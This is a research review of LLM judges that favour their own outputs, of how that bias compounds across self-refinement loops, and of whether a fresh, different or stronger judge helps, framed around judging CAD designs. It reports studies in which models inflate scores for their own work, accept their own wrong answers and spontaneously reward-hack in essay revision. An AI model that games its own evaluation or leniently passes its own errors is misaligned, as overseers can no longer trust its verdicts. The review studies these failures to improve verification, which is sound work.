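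Pombal and colleagues found evidence that the five judges in their panel shared errors, though they came from different model families. On tests that every program failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which ones to wrongly pass. The panel still helped, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18.

### Possible causes

Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that familiarity is one possible cause, with judges giving higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. Since a model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, it should rate its own text especially highly. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine open models by comparing only the programs most predictable to each judge. The judges were still 1.48 times as likely to accept their own failed programs as those of unrelated models, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

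Style may also be a cause. The bias shrank when Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. After one such rewrite, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a related 70-billion-parameter model. Some bias remained, so the content of the answers may matter as well.

Barkhordar and Thapa studied style in code, where it is easier to remove. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which programs they had written. The models did little better than chance when shown one program at a time, with accuracies of 49% to 58% after correcting for how readily they claimed authorship. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok's 82% of the time when shown both, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku usually labeled GPT-5's longer, better-documented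 programs as its own.

The researchers then removed comments, explanatory text and type labels from the programs and replaced variable names with neutral ones. The programs still passed the same tests. Ten of the 12 results they rechecked were now at about chance, and Haiku's preference for its own code, the one clear case of self-preference, disappeared.

This makes another of Pombal and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their judges had a ratio of 1.88 for failed programs that they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those that they didn't. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' theory that recognition causes self-preference. But a program's length or neat documentation might lead a judge both to think it wrote the program and to accept it.

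Training two models on the same data may make them favour each other's outputs and reduce their preference for their own. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, their DBG scores fell to 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper reports two inconsistent sets of starting scores, but both show a drop for Llama and at least a slight drop for Qwen. In a refinement loop, lower self-preference would help, but a judge that learned the same habits as the generator might also share its mistakes.

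### Telling the judge whose work it sees

When a model judges its own work in the same conversation, the context shows that it wrote the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured the effect of this information separately from the effect of style. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models wrote no text of their own, so a judge couldn't recognise a selection by its wording. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten models scored them on four seven-point scales.

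Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But other judges also scored some of those selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero. This result excludes two judges whose scores hardly varied. At least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring points of each scale. Including these judges raised the average self-preference to 0.18 points, although there was no significant average effect in a statistical model that let each judge have its own bias.

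Individual judges may still be biased despite that average, since their estimated biases varied by about half a point in either direction. A refinement loop typically uses one judge, so a bias that cancels out across ten models could still matter.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

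All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. The effect was smaller in a follow-up with research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered feasibility scores.

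These results support judging the design in a fresh context, without telling the judge who made it. Saying that another model made it might make the verdicts stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because the judge could reject more good parts along with the bad ones.

Results with ordinary text are less reassuring than Chae and colleagues' first experiment. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Neither differences in quality nor knowledge of who wrote the answers explained this. These judges could use wording as a cue, and they ranked answers against one another. Either factor could explain why the result differs from Chae and colleagues'.

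However, *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to children, found no strong tendency for judges to favour outputs from their own model families. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone. It was also the judge that agreed least with people. Self-preference seems to vary with the model and the task, so a designer can't assume a fixed amount of it.

### From captions to renders

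Renders hide many of the cues that seem to cause self-preference in text. If the same software draws every flange in the same material from the same cameras, the judge can't see comments, wording or the length of the program. It can still see design habits, such as rounding edges. The models in Chae and colleagues' study had similar habits when choosing story ingredients. A simple program could identify which model made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, yet the judges showed no clear average preference for their own selections. This suggests that self-preference from renders alone may be weak, although choosing story ingredients is very different from designing a flange.

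A judge that also reads the code regains many of those cues. CADSmith's judge reads the code, so removing comments and standardising variable names might make it less biased. This would be easy to do but could also remove useful information. In Li and colleagues' Seek-CAD, withholding the generator's written reasoning from the judge made the finished parts worse.

A model with no self-preference may still approve its own errors, because hiding which model made a design doesn't correct the judge's mistaken assumptions, such as a wrong bolt clearance.

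No published study seems to have tested directly whether VLMs favour renders of their own 3D designs. The closest experiment uses web pages. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet criticises pictures of pages coded by three models: itself, Claude 4.5 Haiku and a small model based on Qwen. The experiment measures how well the system improves the pages, not whether Sonnet overlooks more faults in its own pages.

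In *Vision2Code* (2026), models write code to reproduce images, including 3D scenes, and VLM judges score the rendered results. The judges agreed strongly with one another and with people, which is indirect evidence against a very large self-preference. But agreement could be just as high if the bias were small or shared by the judges.

CAD would be a good place to test whether models rate their own outputs too highly, because measurements of the solid can show which parts are wrong. Researchers could then calculate Pombal and colleagues' ratio without relying on other models' ratings.

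## Does self-judging get worse over repeated rounds?

A judge that slightly overrates a part does limited harm if it checks the part once. In a refinement loop, it scores each version, and its mistakes affect which version is kept. The overrating can therefore grow from round to round even if the judge never changes.

### How a small bias builds up

Many loops keep a revision only if it scores higher than the current version. The table shows a hypothetical flange over four revisions under this rule, with quality and scores rated from 0 to 100.

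| Version | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 70 | +2 | 72 | Starting point |
| Revision 1 | 71 | −4 | 67 | Rejected |
| Revision 2 | 69 | +6 | 75 | Kept |
| Revision 3 | 72 | −1 | 71 | Rejected |
| Revision 4 | 68 | +9 | 77 | Kept |

The judge's errors average only 2.4 points, but the rule favours the versions the judge overrates most, so the final flange is overrated by 9 points. The flange's score rose from 72 to 77 while its true quality fell from 70 to 68, and the loop discarded revision 3, the best of the five.

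Even a judge with no bias on average produces this effect. Suppose all the versions are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected overrating of the top-scoring version is then

overrating = 3 × the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution

where *n* is the number of versions. This gives 1.7 points after one revision, 3.8 after five and 4.8 after ten. Statisticians call it the winner's curse.

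In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much scores overstated accuracy in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as solving mathematics problems. Each loop kept a rewrite if it led to more correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. Answers were scored against an answer key, so self-preference could not affect the scores. The final scores still exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so the loops had many chances to accept a bad rewrite by luck.

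A designer can tell a lucky score from a systematic mistake by having the judge score the surviving version again in a fresh context. Lucky scores will drop on average, but a judge that misread the part will probably misread it again.

Loops that stop as soon as the judge accepts a part, like CADSmith's, have a related problem, because each round gives a wrong part another chance to be accepted. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong parts, its verdicts are independent, and every revision is still wrong, the chance that it accepts a wrong part within five checks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

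### Ten rounds of translation

The best-known evidence that self-judging gets worse comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. They tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, on translation, mathematics and writing a text that contains about 30 given words. Each model criticised its own output, revised it and kept the revision only if its own score for it was higher. The researchers defined

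bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the output's true score)

A translation loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25, so the bias can range from −25 to 25. Xu and colleagues estimated most of the true scores with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. For three of the models, a person also scored Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first round and after the tenth.

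| Model | Own score, before → after | Human score, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had barely changed. (Gemini's reported starting bias is 9.62, but its scores imply about 8.4, which would make its increase slightly larger.) GPT-3.5's bias grew least because its scores were already close to the maximum.

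In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation describes four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. The first revision calls the rats healthy but keeps the contradiction. The human score fell to −12, while GPT-4's rose to −10. The second revision calls them non-diabetic but still says they developed diabetes. The human score returned to −11, but GPT-4 found no errors and gave it a perfect 0. Over two rounds, the bias (GPT-4's score minus the human's) grew from 0 to 11, although the revisions fixed none of the main errors.

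The human scores come from one graduate student, who marked 50 translations per model at each stage. A second rater might have been more or less strict, but if they were equally strict at both stages, the measured bias would still grow by the same amount. Most of that growth also comes from the models' own scores, which don't depend on the rater. The student's marks matter mainly as evidence that translation quality stayed flat, which BLEURT also supports.

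It is less clear that the models were favouring their own work. The formula compares a model's scores with a person's, so a model that scores all work leniently also has a high bias. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by having the models score translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated these translations at first, but their bias rose after they paraphrased them in their own style. The models rated the paraphrases as better than the originals, although they were worse.

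In another experiment, selection alone increased the bias. Three open models each produced several translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest, without any criticism or revision. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. It rose from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model. So the bias can grow even if the judge doesn't become more lenient over time. Selection can't explain GPT-4's initial bias of 8.06, though, because there was nothing to select from at that point.

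The loop can still be useful even when the bias grows. In the task that required using given words, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained all the words rose from about 2% to 20% in five rounds. Its bias grew because its estimate of its own progress rose even faster.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues found that bias grew less in larger models. On the Yoruba translations, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept rising. But even GPT-4's bias rose by 6.5 points.

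Accurate outside feedback worked better. A separate model, InstructScore, marked the location, type and severity of each error but didn't supply the correction. With its feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations over five rounds, as measured by BLEURT. In the example with the mice, human raters' score for GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and to −1 after two, and the final version had the right animals, age and medical history.

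However, InstructScore had access to the reference translation, so this result is an upper limit on what an outside judge might achieve. When a CAD loop has no reference part, the closest equivalent is a kernel measurement that contradicts a dimension in the prompt.

### Spoiling correct answers

A loop can also do harm by changing correct answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, with no outside feedback. The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

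| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop at each correct answer, GPT-4's accuracy instead rose to 97.5%. This loop can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the comparison shows how much accuracy depends on knowing when to stop. The wording of the review request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point with one alternative wording.

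These losses differ from the growing bias reported in *Pride and Prejudice*. Huang and colleagues' loop has no rule for keeping the better version, so a model that misjudges a good answer can replace it with a worse one. Keeping the best-scoring version guards against this only if the score is reliable.

### What the judge remembers

A judge can become more lenient over the course of a conversation even when its scores aren't used to choose between versions. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model revised and judged the essays, and each revision replaced the previous version whatever its score. Twenty-three human annotators also scored the essays, with three assigned to each essay and none seeing two versions of the same one.

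GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose over repeated rounds, while human scores stalled and then fell. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its later essays rose. When GPT-3.5 judged each essay without the earlier dialogue, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, even though one of them saw more history than before. One suggested explanation is that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

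*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in single judgments. Ten models, including GPT-5, tended to rate their own code more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one, especially when the code was wrong.

A fresh context is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the models received only the latest version and its feedback at each step, and their bias still grew.

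### An audit of visual self-checking

A CAD judge has to interpret pictures, unlike a judge of translations or essays. The most detailed evidence on images comes from VeriMap, an audit by Jin and colleagues that covers five sets of questions about medical images. It is the source of the 71.0% false-acceptance rate for six VLMs that checked their own answers.

To separate self-confirmation from leniency, the researchers collected 122,364 verdicts by all six models on one another's wrong answers and their own. They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

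log-odds of acceptance = judge's leniency + how convincing the author's errors are + dataset + own-error effect

It also adjusts for individual questions and answers. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 75% chance of acceptance means odds of 3.

An invented example with two models shows why all the terms are necessary. Judge A accepts 90% of its own errors and 75% of B's, while judge B accepts 75% of A's errors and 50% of its own. For both judges, the odds of accepting an error are three times as high if A made it, so A's errors are more convincing. A is also more lenient, because its odds of accepting either model's errors are three times B's. These two differences explain all four rates, so there is no own-error effect, even though A's rates alone look like favouritism. If A instead accepted 96% of its own errors, its odds would be 24 instead of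 9, and the extra factor of 2.7 would be an own-error effect.

All six real models had such an effect. The first column of figures in the table gives the factor by which a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer rose when the judge had produced that answer. The other two columns come from a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They give the difference, in percentage points, between how often each judge accepted its own answers and how often it accepted other models' answers, after similar adjustments.

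| Judge | Factor for its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

A judge that would accept 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept about 78% of its own errors at a factor of 2.32, and about 93% at a factor of 8.53.

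The smaller test shows that the judges favoured their own right answers too. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, mainly because of Gemma, Lingshu and Huatuo. Qwen and MedGemma favoured their right and wrong answers almost equally, and Phi favoured its right answers more. So some of these models may find their own answers more plausible, whether right or wrong. In a refinement loop, a judge that favours its own designs lets more wrong ones through, even if it favours its right ones just as much.

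A fresh attempt rarely helped and repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. In a related check on 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

The pictures also influenced the verdicts less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced an image with the most similar other image, the judges still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones. This doesn't prove that the judges ignored the picture, because the replacement may sometimes have shown the same medical finding. But a judge of 3D designs could similarly approve a flange based more on its description than on its image.

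### Five rounds with the same judge

Jin and colleagues then ran the models in a loop. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a fresh context, then received the verdict and explanation in the prompt for its next attempt. After five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but judged correct. The models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

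Self-judging did most of its harm early. By the end, the judge had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the initially wrong cases, but the later rounds added only about 9 to 15 percentage points to that figure. If it had accepted 71% of wrong answers independently in each round, it would have wrongly accepted almost every case at least once by the fifth round. Instead, the judge seems to have mostly repeated its first verdict, so the extra rounds preserved errors more than they created new ones.

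In a separate run on two of the datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 17.2 percentage points, far more than any other model. In the main experiment, feedback from MirageCheck, which uses narrower visual questions, prevented the average decline, so repeated rounds don't have to make answers worse.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a leading model that judges a CAD part, partly because the six models are small and the questions are medical. Five VLMs tested on both medical and general images accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical ones. Medical questions also usually have short answers, whereas a judge's comment on a flange can identify a specific feature to change.

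### Tests on newer models

Tests on stronger models give mixed results. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, found that several rounds of self-refinement changed models' scores by only −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than similar models that don't. Telling a model exactly what to fix helped much more, except with small models.

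*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tests a loop similar to the one in a CAD system. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite writes code to reproduce a table from a picture, then lists the errors in its code and revises it seven times. A fixed program scores how closely each version matches the correct table, from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, as 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average hardly changed.

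Refinement did produce better versions, but the judge didn't reliably score them highest. On the financial tables, the versions it scored highest were worse on average than the first drafts. Kim also had GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model choose among the versions of 75 financial tables, and neither did clearly better than random choice. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from these outside judges.

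Self-preference doesn't explain the decline, because in a comparison on 99 tables, quality fell just as much when the generator received no criticism, only a general request to improve its work. Revising was risky because the generator rewrote parts that were already right. In a separate run without criticism, telling the generator to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly called for a change cut the share of financial tables with severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8%. However, some of the apparent damage came from reasonable layouts that didn't follow the dataset's conventions, and the average decline was much smaller or absent in later runs.

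A separate, stronger judge can also make an error persist across rounds. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. Each of the 12 rounds produced eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from the judge and half from visible tests. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether the programs were correct.

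One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got a high score but failed the hidden tests, because they also merged ranges with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus, the judge, found the faulty line and cited it as a reason for giving full marks. When Opus tried to solve the task, it succeeded in one of three attempts and made similar mistakes in the other two. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and as the judge it let only four wrong programs through.

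The gap between score and correctness appeared in the first round and never closed, much as in the medical loop. On a second task, the loop recovered after 37 and 41 wrong programs got high scores, and every program was correct by the last round. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start and no gap appeared. The experiment shows that a strong outside judge can fail repeatedly, but four small tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

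Gozel also had the judge solve each task before seeing any candidates, then compare the candidates with its own solution. On the ranges task, where the judge's solution was correct, no wrong program got a high score. On the second task, where the judge's solution was wrong, the number of wrong programs with high scores rose to 50 and 75.

Models also vary widely in how readily they accept their own revisions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%. A model that accepts nearly every draft filters out few bad ones, though a high rejection rate doesn't show that the model rejected the right drafts.

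The 3D results so far can't show whether a judge's bias grows over repeated rounds. Four of the five models in Gao and colleagues' self-critique test produced lower-scoring objects after revision, but the revisions themselves could have lowered the scores, as they did with Kim's tables. In CADSmith, only one part went through a second revision. Testing whether bias grows would require a loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds and records the judge's verdict and the part's measured errors in each round.

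## Is it a different model or a stronger one that helps?

A separate, stronger judge can differ from the generator in four ways. It starts in a fresh context, and it is a different model, with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It may also belong to a different model family and be more capable. CADSmith's judge differs from its generator in all of these ways except family, so the results can't show which difference matters.

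The answer affects cost. A fresh context is almost free, while a stronger judge usually costs more per call and a judge from another company requires a second supplier. No published study seems to have varied all four factors in a CAD loop, but several have varied some of them on text or code.

Khullar and colleagues changed only the context and found that models judged their own code more leniently in the conversation that produced it. Lu and colleagues, who introduced the verifier gain, had dozens of models judge one another's solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment focused on ability. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviewers of code and documents. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) replaces the judge with agreement among several models.

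| Study | Context | Weights | Family | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Varied | Same | Same | Same |
| Lu and colleagues | Always fresh | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Zhou and colleagues | Always fresh | Varied | Mixed, not compared | Varied |
| Song | Varied | Varied only along with family | Varied | Varied, one model per level |
| Liu | Always fresh | Varied | Varied | Held equal in one test |

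### 37 models judging one another

Lu and colleagues' study, the broadest of these, covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main results come from the 21 that had completed post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason at length. These 21 belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek groups. The nine benchmarks range from mathematics and science questions to Sudoku puzzles and matrix multiplication, and a program can check every answer.

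Each model solved the problems and then judged its own solutions and those of other models. The judge received the problem and a solution, reasoned step by step and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt described the solution as a student's answer, whichever model had produced it. Every check took place in a fresh context, so any differences come from the judge's weights, family or ability.

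Lu and colleagues first tested whether their gain formula predicts real improvements. For 144 pairs of models, the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The improvement in accuracy followed the formula, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

The gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat.

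Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Stronger models therefore gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did, but they were more useful as judges of other families.

Lu and colleagues found the same effect when they compared Qwen models before and after post-training. The post-trained models solved more problems, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. They also got better at judging answers from other model families. This comparison comes closest to varying ability alone, although post-training also changes how a model writes and reasons.

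The researchers then measured how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the two models came from different families. A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the judge, gave the same result. This measure adjusts for each solver's average, so it roughly compares different judges of the same solver. The pattern therefore can't be due to some solvers making errors that are harder to spot.

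The study defines a model family narrowly. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, though one company made both, and its DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Many of its cross-family pairs are therefore related, so an unrelated judge might help more than the averages suggest.

The gains also depended on the task. Judging helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku grid, can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with factual questions, where the judge needs the same knowledge as the solver. Checking a flange involves both. Any competent judge can see that a 56 mm bolt circle doesn't match the 60 mm in the prompt, but it needs to know the right clearance for an M6 bolt to tell that a 6.0 mm hole is too small.

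### Why the strongest models gain least from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while they solve a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed every mistake it can recognise, checking again won't improve its answer.

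Suppose a generator produces initial designs for 100 flanges, and 30 are bad. It can identify 18 of these as wrong but not the other 12.

| When the generator checks | Correct flanges before judging | Judge | Accepted flanges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only afterwards | 70 of 100 | The generator itself | 70 of 82 (85%) |
| While designing | 88 of 100 | The generator itself | 88 of 100 (88%) |
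| While designing | 88 of 100 | Another model that recognises 6 of the 12 | 88 of 94 (94%) |

The gain from self-checking falls from 15 points to zero, and the generator's false-acceptance rate rises from 40% (12 of 30) to 100% (12 of 12). Yet the generator's parts are better than before, and its ability to spot faults hasn't changed. A model may therefore have a high false-acceptance rate on its own work because it removed the obvious errors earlier.

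The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A model can write "wait" in a solution without successfully checking anything, and the comparison covers only four groups of models.

Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern, because the gain can't exceed the generator's share of wrong answers. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones adds 25 points for a generator that is right half the time, but only about 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong generator, while the other families it judges include many weak ones, so the gains would differ even if the judge treated every generator alike.

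### How much the judge's ability matters

Mistakes by strong models are also harder for any judge to find. Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the generators got stronger, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. A strong model may therefore seem lenient toward itself partly because its remaining errors are hard to find. In a study of medical images, Jin and colleagues adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were and still found extra leniency, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

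Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but how much this helped depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's problem-solving ability. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain threshold.

A strong judge can make up for a weak generator. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of a smaller and a larger Gemma 2 model, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.7%. This supports CADSmith's arrangement. With strong generators, however, GPT-4o helped little, and no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

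These experiments filtered 64 independent attempts at each problem, so they don't measure whether a strong judge also writes comments that lead to better revisions.

### Outside reviewers for code and documents

Unlike CADSmith, Song's experiment compares reviews by the generator in a fresh context with reviews by models from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Opus and three outside models reviewed the items in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

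This score is again called F1, but here it measures how well a reviewer finds errors instead of surface accuracy. It combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that matched a planted one.

| Reviewer | Context | Knows the original request | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | Yes | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | No | 39.8% | 32.1% |
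| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | No | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh | No | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | No | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | Yes | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | Yes | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh | Yes | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review | Same conversation | Yes | 22.7% | 21.7% |

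The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Opus in a fresh context, but the difference is not statistically significant. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh Opus review, and it was worse.

The fairest way to test whether a different model helps is to compare reviewers given the same prompt. When the prompt left out the original request, the outside models scored 32.1%, 29.0% and 27.0%, two above Opus's 28.6% and one below. When the prompt included the request, the strongest and weakest outside models differed by 8.3 points, more than any outside model had differed from Opus without it. This is weak evidence that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model, because the 8.3-point gap would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

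The benefit of an outside reviewer was clearer when Song combined two reviews. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference. But on the 29 pieces where both pairs could be scored, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. Most of the improvement could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

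The two models also missed many of the same errors. Opus found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96.

The results on code, which are relevant to a CAD designer, are less favourable to an outside model. Opus in a fresh context scored 40.7% on the Python code, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model scored higher than all four with Opus. The reversal on code may be due to chance, because there were only ten pieces of each kind and these differences were not tested.

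By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false complaints came from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. An outside judge of CAD designs could similarly reject a valid CadQuery command it had never seen.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports. It has a single author. The Opus reviews came from earlier work, and no raw model output survives to verify them. Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them. A program matched complaints to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It compared words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews caught.

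The planted errors may also cause the experiment to underestimate the value of an outside judge. Opus inserted them deliberately, so it could presumably recognize them as wrong. Self-judging is most likely to miss mistakes that the generator would judge to be correct, and the planted errors don't include these.

Song also reanalysed data from an earlier benchmark of real model errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review from a different model raised the share of faulty responses caught by 0.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

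### Different models often make the same mistakes

An outside judge helps only when its mistakes differ from the generator's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

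Two models gave matching wrong answers more often when they came from the same family and when they were more capable, but the relative importance of these two factors varied. The table gives the estimated increases in percentage points. The last row adds up the published effects for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| What two models have in common | 71 models | 349 models |
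|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same architecture | not available | 7.6 |
| Both well above average in accuracy | 13.5 | 5.0 |

In the smaller collection, two strong models from different companies would therefore share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company, so choosing a stronger judge can reduce one advantage of choosing a different model.

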